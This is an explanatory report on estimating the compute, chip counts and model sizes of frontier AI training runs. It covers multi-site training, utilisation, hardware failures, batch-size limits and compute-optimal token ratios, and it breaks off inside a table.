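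Technical problems seem to have contributed. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays on the network and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Mixed hardware is awkward for training because the chips have to finish each step together, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Colossus 1 itself held both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* suggests this was a key reason for the rental. The headline overstates the problem, since xAI had trained Grok 3 at Colossus. Connecting the site to other data centres was apparently harder than training on it alone.

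Colossus 1 made up about 45% of SpaceXAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. Because of this one rental contract, a forecaster who assumed that the company would train its next model on every chip it owned would have overestimated the chips available by almost a factor of two. The agreement has since grown to as much as $3.1 billion a month, but SpaceXAI could get the chips back. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

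Google, SpaceX's second large tenant, pays it $920 million a month. The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business* reports that Meta also plans to sell spare capacity.

### The largest system or a share of the fleet

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scaling of AI training, argues that forecasters should start from the largest system whose chips can train together rather than from fleet totals or annual budgets. For example, OpenAI was expected to spend about $3 billion on training in 2024, enough to rent more than 300,000 H100s for six months at $2 per H100-hour. No known training system was that large, so most of the money must have paid for smaller jobs.

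He then starts from the hardware instead. The largest clusters of mid-2023 to early 2024 had about 20,000 H100s. Four months on one of them costs around $115 million and yields 8e25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, about twice the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar figure in June 2024, when he said that models then in use had cost about $100 million to train. Starting from the budget would have overstated the cost of a run by a factor of about 25.

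Announcements about future capacity can be misread in the same way. After Nvidia agreed to invest in OpenAI as OpenAI added 10 gigawatts of capacity, one forecaster predicted a 10-gigawatt OpenAI cluster for 2027 or 2028. The forecaster withdrew the prediction after Nesov pointed out that the 10 gigawatts was the total across all of OpenAI's data centres, which would not form a single training system.

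Nesov also uses a fleet-based rule, assuming that about a third of a developer's fleet goes to pretraining. This share isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 9.6%, because it applies only while the run lasts. Using a third of a fleet for 100 days takes only about 9% of the fleet's annual capacity. OpenAI spent roughly $480 million of its $6.8 billion 2024 cloud computing bill, or 7%, on final training runs for several models. Nesov's assumption is therefore a little generous for 2024, which is acceptable because the estimate is meant as a ceiling.

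Estimating the largest training run from a share of the fleet doesn't always give the same result as estimating it from the largest single system. OpenAI had roughly 400,000 to 500,000 H100e at the end of 2024. A third of that is 130,000 to 170,000, not far from the 100,000 H100s in the industry's largest systems at the time. A year later, a third of OpenAI's fleet was about 580,000 H100e, while the two buildings running at Abilene held about 255,000. A run on a third of the fleet would then have needed more chips than Abilene had, and probably more than one site.

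### What training sends between sites

The usual way to divide a run between sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of every batch of text. It then calculates a gradient, a list with one number for each parameter that tells the software how to adjust it. The sites combine their gradients, make the same adjustment to every copy, and move on to the next batch. Two quantities decide whether the network can keep up:

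data sent per step = total parameters × bits per gradient value

time per step = 6 × active parameters × tokens per batch ÷ FLOP/s delivered

The first formula uses total parameters because a batch contains so much text that nearly every expert in a mixture-of-experts model processes some of it and needs updating. Raising the ratio of total to active parameters therefore adds traffic without adding computation that can run while the data is being sent, which makes these models harder to train across sites than dense ones.

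Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in one place, but the run shows how fast a link between distant sites would need to be. Its main batches held about 16 million tokens, so 15.6 trillion tokens took about a million steps. If the run lasted 68 days, each step took about six seconds. At 16 bits per value, the gradient is 6.5 terabits. Long-distance training therefore needs dedicated fibre, because an ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 11 minutes to send the gradient, during which the chips could have completed more than 100 steps.

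Developers also split individual layers, and even single matrix multiplications, across chips. This requires the chips to exchange data many times within a training step, so developers keep those chips at the same site.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Most of its computation goes into generating attempts, and each copy of the model can do that alone. A remote site sends back text and scores, which are much smaller than gradients. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token, come to 40 gigabytes, while one gradient for a model with 2 trillion total parameters is 4 terabytes. The site needs new copies of the parameters from time to time, but it can keep generating attempts with a slightly old version until they arrive. The chips that update the model still need fast links with each other, but they can all be at one site.

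### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines whether the distance between data centres would prevent a pretraining run far larger than any so far. Its scenario uses 10 gigawatts of power, more than any single US power plant can supply. The power would come from 23 gas-fired plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Each plant would have a data centre beside it, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre would join the data centres in a ring. The plants' owners may not be willing to supply data centres, so the scenario only illustrates that the power exists.

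A GB200 NVL72 rack draws 132 kilowatts. Adding 10% for other computing equipment and multiplying by 1.35 for cooling and building loads brings this to 196 kilowatts, so 10 gigawatts would run about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. Each rack's FP8 peak is 3.6e17 FLOP/s without sparsity, so the combined peak is about 1.8e22 FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, the racks would perform 4.8e28 FLOP in 100 days, which the analysts round to 5e28. That is about 100 times their estimate for Grok 4. The same chips would perform half as many operations in BF16.

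The analysts assume a model with 72 trillion total parameters, 4 trillion of them active, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. They chose pure pretraining as the hardest case for the network, but they expect a real run of this size to use much of its compute for reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

The sites can synchronise less often if batches are larger, but beyond the critical batch size, extra text in a batch barely improves each adjustment to the model's weights. Published experiments suggest that this limit grows with about the square root of the amount of training data. Extrapolating from them gives a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run would take 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each.

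The analysts allow the exchange to add at most 5% to the run, or about 250 milliseconds per step. They use an algorithm that sends data both ways around the ring, so each link carries about one gradient's worth of data in each direction, however many sites there are. A gradient of 72 trillion 16-bit values is 1.15 petabits, which a link of 6 petabits per second would carry in about 190 milliseconds. Travel time through the fibre adds 24 milliseconds. The total is within the limit even if the chips sit idle during the exchange. In practice, the software can start sending gradients for some layers while it is still calculating the rest.

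Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Carrying it would take about 120 pairs of fibres along the route. Laying them would cost about $290 million, and the switches another $120 million, for a total of $410 million. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build and the racks about $150 billion, so the network adds less than 0.2% to the total cost. Money would not be the obstacle even if the analysts have underestimated the network's cost by a factor of ten, but getting permits to lay fibre across many states might be.

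The batch size is a weaker part of the plan. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used batches of at most 63 million tokens, but it trained on far less data. Applying the square-root rule to its batches gives about 730 million tokens for a run of this size, and the exchange would then lengthen each step by about 7%. The plan would still work at that batch size, but nobody has tested the rule with anything close to 2,000 trillion tokens. If batches could not usefully grow beyond 63 million tokens, a 100-day run would have only 0.27 seconds per step, and the exchange would lengthen each step by almost 80% unless the software hid some of the delay. More fibre would not solve the problem completely, because the signal's travel time alone is 9% of such a step.

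Epoch AI's analysts conclude that a training run across many sites is feasible, but that developers would rather avoid one. More links mean more failures, and a new training method might need more communication than long-distance fibre can carry. A method that works across sites will also work within one, but the reverse isn't always true. The analysts expect developers to build the largest sites they can get power for, and to use many sites mainly for runs above 10 gigawatts. Given this preference, Nesov argues that a developer planning a much larger pretraining run would want a much larger single site to keep its options open, so the absence of such sites suggests that developers have no such plans.

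### Multi-site training in practice

Developers already split training runs across buildings and data centres. Google used data parallelism to divide the training of Gemini 2.5 among several data centre buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the run needed between 2 and 20 pods of 8,960 TPUs, probably in two to four buildings close together, and drew 20 to 200 megawatts in total. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said it had pretrained the model across several data centres at once, but gave no distances or chip counts. In a May 2025 test, Nvidia trained a model of 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Training at that distance is therefore manageable for a model of that size, but a frontier run might not work as well.

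Microsoft has described a plan to connect its large AI data centres, including the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, so that one training run can use several regions. Google intends to use its Virgo network, introduced in 2026, to run one whole campus as a single system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

Meta has published the most detail. It once emptied five working data centres to combine 129,000 H100s into a single system, according to Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta* (2026). Lockwood's *Meta's GB200 cluster* (2026) describes another Meta cluster with 83,000 GPUs in five 30-megawatt buildings, or about 16,600 GPUs per building. A forecaster who assumed that a training run must fit inside one building would have underestimated this cluster fivefold.

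Meta's newest cluster, Prometheus, covers a wider area around New Albany, Ohio. Each building has its own fast network, and a layer of switches that Meta calls backend aggregation joins the buildings. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives a capacity of 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions. That is three to eight times what Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan needs for each link, though over much shorter distances. At 16 petabits per second, sending the 32-terabit gradient of a model with 2 trillion total parameters would take 2 milliseconds.

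The chips still can't exchange data as freely with distant chips as with nearby ones. The local networks can typically send about 4.5 times as much data as their links to the aggregation layer can carry. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* reports that some of the buildings are more than 100 kilometres apart and that Meta's training software keeps the most urgent traffic inside the local networks where it can. By October 2026 Meta had finished the first phase and used it to train its Muse Wonder models. This is good evidence that the design works for real models, but it doesn't show that any single run used every building.

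Meta announced Prometheus as a one-gigawatt cluster and now expects it to hold about a million GPUs. At 2.1 kilowatts each, however, a gigawatt of IT power would run only about 480,000 GB200 GPUs. Either the finished cluster will draw much more than a gigawatt, or the million figure refers to dies, with two in each GPU. In each group of 72 linked GPUs, 64 work and eight are kept idle as spares, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов*. A forecaster should therefore subtract 11% from the chip count when estimating the size of a training run there.

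### Building, site, region or fleet

OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2026 shows how much the choice of unit matters. Abilene's eight buildings hold about 1.02 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and suggests that its computing power will roughly quadruple that year, which would bring the fleet to about 7 million H100e. The table keeps the earlier example's assumptions: BF16, 40% utilisation, 100 days, and a dense model with 20 tokens per parameter. The regional figure is hypothetical and assumes three linked sites, each as large as Abilene.

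| Chips in the run | H100-equivalents | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Abilene building | 128,000 | 4.4e26 | 1.9 trillion |
| The whole Abilene site | 1.02 million | 3.5e27 | 5.4 trillion |
| A third of the fleet | 2.3 million | 8.0e27 | 8.2 trillion |
| A region with three such sites | 3.1 million | 1.0e28 | 9.3 trillion |
| The entire fleet | 7 million | 2.4e28 | 14 trillion |

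Training compute differs by a factor of 55 between the first and last rows, and model size by a factor of about seven. One building is too low a limit for developers that have connected their buildings, as Google and Meta have. At the other extreme, using the entire fleet would mean shutting down ChatGPT for 100 days.

When nothing is known about a developer's long-distance network, the safest assumption is that a training run can use only the chips at one site. Assuming a third of the fleet instead raises the estimated model size by a factor of only 1.5, so a forecaster can report both estimates without making the range too wide to be useful. Counting all the chips in a region requires evidence about the network connecting the sites, such as Meta has published for Prometheus, because SpaceX's difficulties with Colossus 1 show that owning several sites doesn't ensure that a developer can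 use them together for one run.

Links between sites constrain a training run much less if most of its computation goes into generating attempts for reinforcement learning. The main limit is then how much of the fleet the developer can spare from serving users. For OpenAI, that is about 3.5 million H100e if it still splits its compute evenly between serving users and other work.

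## How much computation does a cluster deliver during a run?

Utilisation accounts for the time that chips spend waiting for data. But published figures usually describe a cluster while it is training and leave out the hours lost to failures, so a careful estimate needs one more factor than the equation used so far:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × share of time spent training × seconds

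### Number formats change the peak

A chip can multiply more numbers per second when each number has fewer bits. These are the peak speeds without sparsity, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s):

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | not supported |
| GPU in a GB200 system | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| GPU in a GB300 system | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

Fewer bits also mean coarser rounding, which can make training less accurate or unstable. Developers reduce these problems by giving each small block of numbers its own scale, as in the 8-bit format MXFP8, and by keeping steps that are sensitive to rounding in higher precision. A run described as 8-bit therefore does some of its arithmetic in 16 bits. For example, attention usually stayed in 16 bits until Nvidia moved it to 8 bits for a set of benchmarks in June 2026.

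On a GB200 system, assuming FP4 instead of BF16 quadruples the peak throughput and doubles the estimated model size. This assumption is risky because Nvidia's own 12,288-GPU training test in November 2026 still used MXFP8.

A utilisation figure also depends on which number format's peak it is measured against. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, measured 558 TFLOP/s per H100 during training. That is 56% of the data-sheet peak in BF16, and would be 28% of the peak in FP8. It is also 70% of 794.5 TFLOP/s, which the paper treats as the most an H100 can achieve in practice.

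A run with lower utilisation can still be faster. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports tests of Llama 3.1 405B on up to 2,304 H100s. Utilisation was about 54% in BF16 and 43% in FP8, or 534 and 851 TFLOP/s per chip. Switching to FP8 doubled the peak but raised speed by only about 60%, because the network and much of the other work did not speed up as much as the multiplications. A forecaster who uses the FP8 peak should therefore assume lower utilisation.

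### What clusters have achieved

Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 is still one of the best-documented large runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a BF16 utilisation of 43% on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384. The batch size stayed the same, so each chip had less work per step on the larger cluster. Utilisation fell to 38% when the model trained on very long texts.

Better software can raise these figures considerably on the same chips. In tests on 128 H100s with a model the size of GPT-3, Patel and Nishball found that BF16 utilisation rose from 34% to 54% during 2024 as Nvidia improved its software. A forecast that relies on the first published measurements of a chip can therefore be too low.

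Blackwell chips have improved in the same way. For training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs, Nvidia reports 606 TFLOP/s per GPU from earlier tests on GB200 systems and a record 1,648 on GB300 systems. The two chips have about the same 8-bit peak, though Nvidia presents the near-threefold gain as the improvement of one generation over the last. Better software made the GB300 system 1.5 times as fast in six months. More software work, larger memory and faster networking probably account for most of the rest of the gain. The choice of software also matters. With JAX, another set of training tools, the same job reached only 1,025 TFLOP/s per GPU, even after a nearly tenfold improvement.

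| Training job | Chips | TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, full run | 16,384 H100s | 405 | 41% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, FP8 benchmark | 2,304 H100s | 851 | 86% | 43% |
| Meta, short test of a dense model | 98,304 H100s | 450 | 46% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia benchmark | 256 GB200 GPUs | 606 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia benchmark | 256 GB300 GPUs | 1,648 | 66% | 33% |
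| Nvidia's internal model, scaling test | 12,288 GB300 GPUs | 1,060 | 42% | 21% |

Only the first row describes a complete training run. Vendors tune their benchmarks carefully, measure speed after the job has warmed up, and don't have to keep a cluster working for months. Nvidia published no utilisation or peak with its two DeepSeek-V3 results, so their percentages here are the reported speeds divided by the peaks above.

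The last row comes from *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), in which an Nvidia team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion total parameters, 130 billion of them active. In a weak-scaling test, which increases the batch in proportion to the number of GPUs, each GPU kept 98.2% of its speed as the team went from 4,096 to 12,288 GPUs. In a strong-scaling test, which keeps the batch fixed, each kept 91.7% as they went from 6,144 to 12,288. These are good results, but they measure only how fast the chips calculated, not how much the model learned.

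Fan and colleagues also show how much one setting can matter. They trained a shortened version of another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 256 GPUs. Each GPU's speed rose from 601 to 944 TFLOP/s when it processed two sequences of text at a time instead of one.

MLPerf Training, a set of standard tests run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, so entrants gain nothing from extra calculations that don't improve the model. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA skaliert bis 10.240 GPUs und Google hält Schritt* gives the results of version 6.1, from November 2026. For DeepSeek-V3, 8,192 GB300 GPUs took 1.53 minutes and 10,240 took 1.38, so 25% more chips increased training speed by about 11%. Google's TPU v7 took 1.70 minutes with 8,192 chips. The TPU has about 92% of the GB300's peak 8-bit performance and ran at 90% of its speed, which suggests similar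 utilisation.

In the previous round, five months earlier, the best time on 8,192 GB300 GPUs was 2.02 minutes. But a test that lasts less than two minutes can't measure how well a cluster keeps running through months of breakdowns.

About 1,000 TFLOP/s per GPU is a reasonable central assumption for a large run on Blackwell chips in late 2026. This is 40% of the BF16 peak or 20% of the FP8 peak, so the earlier examples, which assumed 40% of the BF16 peak, use about the right speed even if the developer trains in FP8. Assuming 40% of the FP8 peak would give 2,000 TFLOP/s per GPU, well above Nvidia's record.

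### Failures and restarts

The chips in an ordinary run finish each step together, so one failure stops them all. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, or one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 419 were unplanned, and about 78% of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. After a failure, the run restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and only three needed significant work by engineers. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

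Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs spent an even larger share of its time training, 95% to 97%. They expected a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Restarting also takes longer on a larger cluster, partly because the GPUs must reconnect, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart could take 10 minutes, leaving 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44% of the time.

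Meta's solution was to divide 98,304 H100s in four buildings into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group drops out for repair and the other 11 carry on. In each 18-minute period, the cluster would stall for 3 minutes, train with 11 groups for 7 minutes, and train with all 12 for 8:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%

The evidence for this figure is thin because Meta tested the full cluster only once, and briefly. Training stalled for about three minutes when engineers shut down a group and for about 100 seconds when it rejoined. The engineers later found ways to remove about 90 seconds of that delay.

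However, a failure every 18 minutes may be too pessimistic. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs to a server, the same rate on 98,304 GPUs would mean one failure every 51 minutes. Even ordinary 10-minute restarts would waste only about 20% of the time at that rate.

Failure rates vary too much between clusters to extrapolate from one to another by chip count alone. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job at Meta. At the same failure rate per chip, the Llama 3 run would have stopped every half hour.

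Multiplying utilisation by the share of time spent training gives about 37% of the BF16 peak for Llama 3.1 405B. For the 98,304-GPU cluster, it gives 36% with Meta's method and 20% with full restarts. A cluster six times larger can deliver almost as much compute per chip, but only if its software can recover from failures without a full restart. Full restarts would reduce the training compute by nearly half and the size of the largest trainable model by about 25%.

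### New racks need months to settle

Installed and powered chips may still be unfit for a long run. Patel and Nishball wrote in August 2025 that nobody had yet completed a large-scale training run on GB200 NVL72 racks, although Nvidia had begun selling Blackwell chips in late 2024. Even the most experienced developers were training their largest models on H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs.

Operators waited to train on GB200 GPUs partly because the software was immature and the copper backplane, the wiring that connects the 72 GPUs in a rack, remained unreliable even after long testing. They also lacked good tools for finding the faults. Each GB200 GPU cost about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, so it had to train at least 1.6 times as fast, counting time lost to breakdowns, to be worth using.

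Smaller projects have had similar trouble with new equipment. The developers of Salamandra, a family of open language models, trained on a cluster that had not yet entered regular service. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that this made faulty GPUs and maintenance stops more likely.

Patel and Nishball expected GB200 systems to improve greatly by the end of 2025. By June 2026, companies had submitted MLPerf entries that used 8,192 of these GPUs together. A forecaster should therefore allow several months between the first working racks of a new design and the start of a large pretraining run. In the meantime, developers can use the racks for smaller jobs, where a fault stops much less work. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, was still at an early stage in November 2026, when its largest MLPerf entry used 1,024 GPUs.

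### Batch size puts a floor under training time

Adding chips shortens a run only if each batch has enough text to keep them busy. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of how to adjust the parameters, so doubling it improves each step and cuts the number of steps needed by about half. This benefit falls off quickly around the critical batch size.

*Power Lines* (2025), a study of batch sizes in pretraining, uses a standard relation between batch size and the amount of text needed to reach a given quality:

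tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

Training takes 10% more text than the minimum at a tenth of the critical batch size, and twice the minimum at the critical size. Increasing the batch further can reduce the number of steps by at most half. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) therefore warns against using the largest batch that the hardware allows.

The critical size depends mainly on how much text the model trains on, and hardly on the size of the model. *Power Lines* cites a formula from an earlier study:

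critical batch size ≈ 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

The formula gives a batch size of about 36 million tokens for Llama 3.1 405B's 15.6 trillion training tokens, and 87 million for 100 trillion. For the 2,000 trillion tokens in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt scenario, it gives about 360 million, a third of the batch size Epoch AI assumed. Researchers derived the formula from a model with only 302 million parameters, so using it for frontier models is a long extrapolation.

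*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size also rises during a run. Meta started training Llama 3.1 405B with batches of 4 million tokens, soon moved to 8 million, and reached 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens of training.

Steps must happen one after another, so the batch size sets a minimum training time:

minimum time = training tokens ÷ batch size × seconds per step

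A training run on 100 trillion tokens, in batches of 100 million tokens, needs a million steps. At 5 seconds per step, the run takes 58 days. More chips can shorten it only by reducing the time per step.

Nvidia's 12,288-GPU test used batches of almost exactly this size. The model's active parameters and the measured speed imply that each step took about 6 seconds, compared with 11 seconds on half as many GPUs. A million steps would take about 70 days on the full cluster and 128 days on half of it. But in the larger test, each GPU already had just one sequence of text per step. To go much faster, the developers would have to split single sequences, or the model itself, among more GPUs.

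The near-perfect weak scaling also depended on larger batches, which grew from 34 million tokens on 4,096 GPUs to 101 million on 12,288. If the critical batch size for a real run were well below 100 million tokens, the cluster would waste much of the added computation despite its high utilisation.

### When moving data takes too long

The more finely developers divide the work, the more time the chips spend moving data instead of calculating. The number of operations needed to multiply two square matrices grows with the cube of their width, but the amount of data grows only with the square, so smaller matrices require more data movement per calculation. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 can do about 299 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory. The matrices must be about 900 numbers wide to keep the chip fully busy.

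Sending data to other chips is slower still. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Meta's network, a signal between GPUs in different buildings takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack. Better communication software shortened the training steps of Meta's Llama 4 models by up to 12%. Even in much smaller training jobs, on up to 4,096 GPUs of the Alps supercomputer, communication limited training more than the chips' peak speed did, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026).

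Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated how large a run could become before these delays seriously reduced utilisation. Their simulation searches for the fastest combination of ways to divide the batch, matrices, layers and experts among chips. They assumed a three-month run with 20 tokens per parameter.

Within a fixed time, a larger run needs proportionally more chips. The work that chips can do at the same moment grows more slowly, because layers and steps must follow in order. Each chip's share eventually becomes too small to keep it busy. The table shows where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain:

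| Hardware | Dense model (FLOP) | Mixture-of-experts model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in 8-GPU servers | 2e28 | 7e28 |
| The same, with delays cut tenfold | 1e29 | 7e28 |
| All H100s joined at NVLink speed | 4e29 | 7e29 |
| NVLink speed and tenfold shorter delays | 5e31 | 1e32 |

NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs in the same server or rack. It joins 8 GPUs in an H100 server and 72 in a GB200 or GB300 rack. In the cluster that Fan and colleagues used, each GPU had 900 gigabytes per second of bandwidth inside its rack and 100 between racks. Bigger racks keep more of the traffic on the fast links, so they should move the limit from the table's first row towards the third. However, a Blackwell GPU calculates about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and needs more data per second to stay busy, which offsets part of the gain.

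Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also calculated a limit on training dense models that holds however many chips are used. They assumed a model with 100 blocks of layers and batches of 4 million tokens. Each training step includes at least four consecutive matrix multiplications per block, and each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, even if it involves very little work. A step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A three-month run has time for about 2.2 billion steps, or 8.8e15 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 4.4e14 parameters, using about 2e31 FLOP.

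Both limits depend heavily on the batch size. In the simplified version of the model, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. Llama 3.1 405B ended training with batches four times as large as the assumed 4 million tokens, which would raise the limit 16-fold for a model of the same depth. If batches could grow much faster with training compute, as an earlier DeepSeek study suggested, the simulated limit for dense models would rise from 2e28 to 3e33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered such fast growth rather optimistic. Their model also assumes that chips never fail, which makes its limits too high.

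Even the lowest threshold, 2e28 FLOP, is above most estimates for late 2026. A 100-day run on all of Abilene would use about 3.5e27 FLOP, less than a fifth of that. OpenAI would need nearly its entire fleet to reach the threshold. For now, data movement is a reason to assume realistic utilisation, but it does not reduce the maximum size of a run any further.

### Why runs last months

A developer could keep the same chips training for several years, but a competitor that started later would have better chips and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when waiting becomes the better choice. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting earlier gives it more training time but locks in older technology. If progress continues at a steady rate g, the value of a run of length d is proportional to:

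d × e^(−g × d)

This is highest when d = 1/g. If better hardware and methods together make training four times as effective each year, g is about 1.39 per year, and the best run length is 0.72 years, or 8.6 months.

The limit on a training run's length depends on which kinds of progress are counted. *The longest training run* gives a limit of 3.55 years if only hardware improves, and 1.22 years if training methods improve too. Using newer estimates of both trends, Epoch AI puts the limit at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It also found that the length of the longest runs was growing by a factor of 1.4 a year and would reach the limit around May 2027.

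The argument assumes that a developer keeps the same chips and methods throughout a run. If it can add newer chips or improve its methods partway through, a long run loses less of its value.

Developers also have good reasons to stop well before the limit. With fourfold yearly progress, a 100-day run achieves about 71% of what the ideal 8.6-month run would, but takes little more than a third of the time, which frees the chips for experiments or another model. A forecaster estimating a ceiling can still reasonably consider the full 8.6 months. Compared with 100 days on the same chips, that raises training compute by a factor of 2.6 and the size of the largest model by a factor of 1.6.

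## How many parameters does a given amount of computation support?

The example with 100,000 H100s assumed 20 tokens per parameter, but a forecaster can put any ratio into the same calculation. With N active parameters and r tokens for each of them, training compute is 6 × N × rN. Solving for N gives:

active parameters = √(training compute ÷ (6 × tokens per parameter))

A fourfold error in compute causes only a twofold error in estimated model size, because a developer with four times the compute would use twice the parameters and twice the text. A fourfold error in the ratio of training tokens to parameters also causes a twofold error in size. But published ratios run from below 2 to about 500, a much wider range than the uncertainty in most chip counts.

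### Measuring the best ratio

A model is compute-optimal if no other split between parameters and tokens would give a lower prediction error for the same training compute. A model that is too small can't represent all the patterns in its training text, while one that is too large uses up the compute before it has trained on enough tokens.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) measured the best split of compute between model size and training text. The team chose nine compute budgets from 6e18 to 3e21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each one, giving smaller models more text so that every run at a given budget used the same compute. At each budget, the error falls and then rises as model size increases, and the lowest point on this curve marks the best size. A line through the nine lowest points then gives an estimate of the best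 size for larger budgets. The team trained more than 400 models across this method and two others.

All three methods showed that parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that ten times the compute called for 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Training software normally shrinks its adjustments to the model towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule of adjustments for every run, so the shorter runs stopped before the adjustments had shrunk and looked worse than they should have. Scaling up GPT-3 to a budget of 6e27 FLOP by Kaplan's rule would give a dense model of about 260 trillion parameters, compared with 7 trillion by Hoffmann and colleagues' rule.

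Google's DeepMind tested its rule by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute it had used for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb. However, one of DeepMind's three methods for estimating the best model size gave 40 billion parameters for the same amount of compute, which implies 60 tokens per parameter.

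Meta repeated the valley method for Llama 3 with budgets up to 1e22 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that extrapolating the fitted line to the planned 3.8e25 FLOP gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Meta followed this estimate of the optimum when it chose 405 billion parameters. The planned run used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest run in the experiment, and Meta trained only one model of that size, so nobody knows whether a different split between parameters and tokens would have done better.

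The best ratio also depends on the training text and the training method. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) found a best ratio of only about 5 tokens per parameter for dense models. The ratios of 20 and 40 are therefore best treated as results from two particular projects.

### Do mixture-of-experts models need more text?

Both of those ratios describe dense models, but most of the largest models now use a mixture of experts. Nesov assumes that such a model needs 120 tokens per active parameter if it has 8 times as many total parameters as active ones, and 240 if it has 30 times as many. He gets these figures by multiplying Llama 3's 40 tokens per parameter by 3 and by 6, factors he read from charts in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, January 2025).

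The study by Abnar and colleagues supports the direction of his adjustment. They trained models in which between 0% and 98% of the experts were inactive for each token. At every compute budget, as the share of inactive experts rose, the best model had more total parameters, fewer active parameters and a lower prediction error. With fewer active parameters, the same compute can process more text, so the ratio of tokens to active parameters rises.

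The factors of 3 and 6 are harder to confirm, because the study gives no table of ratios. It does give a formula fitted to the results:

error = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

N is total parameters, D is tokens, S is the share of experts that are inactive, and the other letters are fitted constants. We can find the best ratio for a given budget by treating 1 − S as the active share of the parameters, setting D to the compute divided by six times the active parameters, and choosing the N that gives the lowest error. The table compares the results with Ludziejewski and colleagues' best configurations for models with 8 and 32 experts. Each entry is the number of tokens per active parameter relative to a dense model with the same training compute.

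| Source | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio of 8, or 8 experts | Ratio of 30, or 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues' formula | 3e19 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
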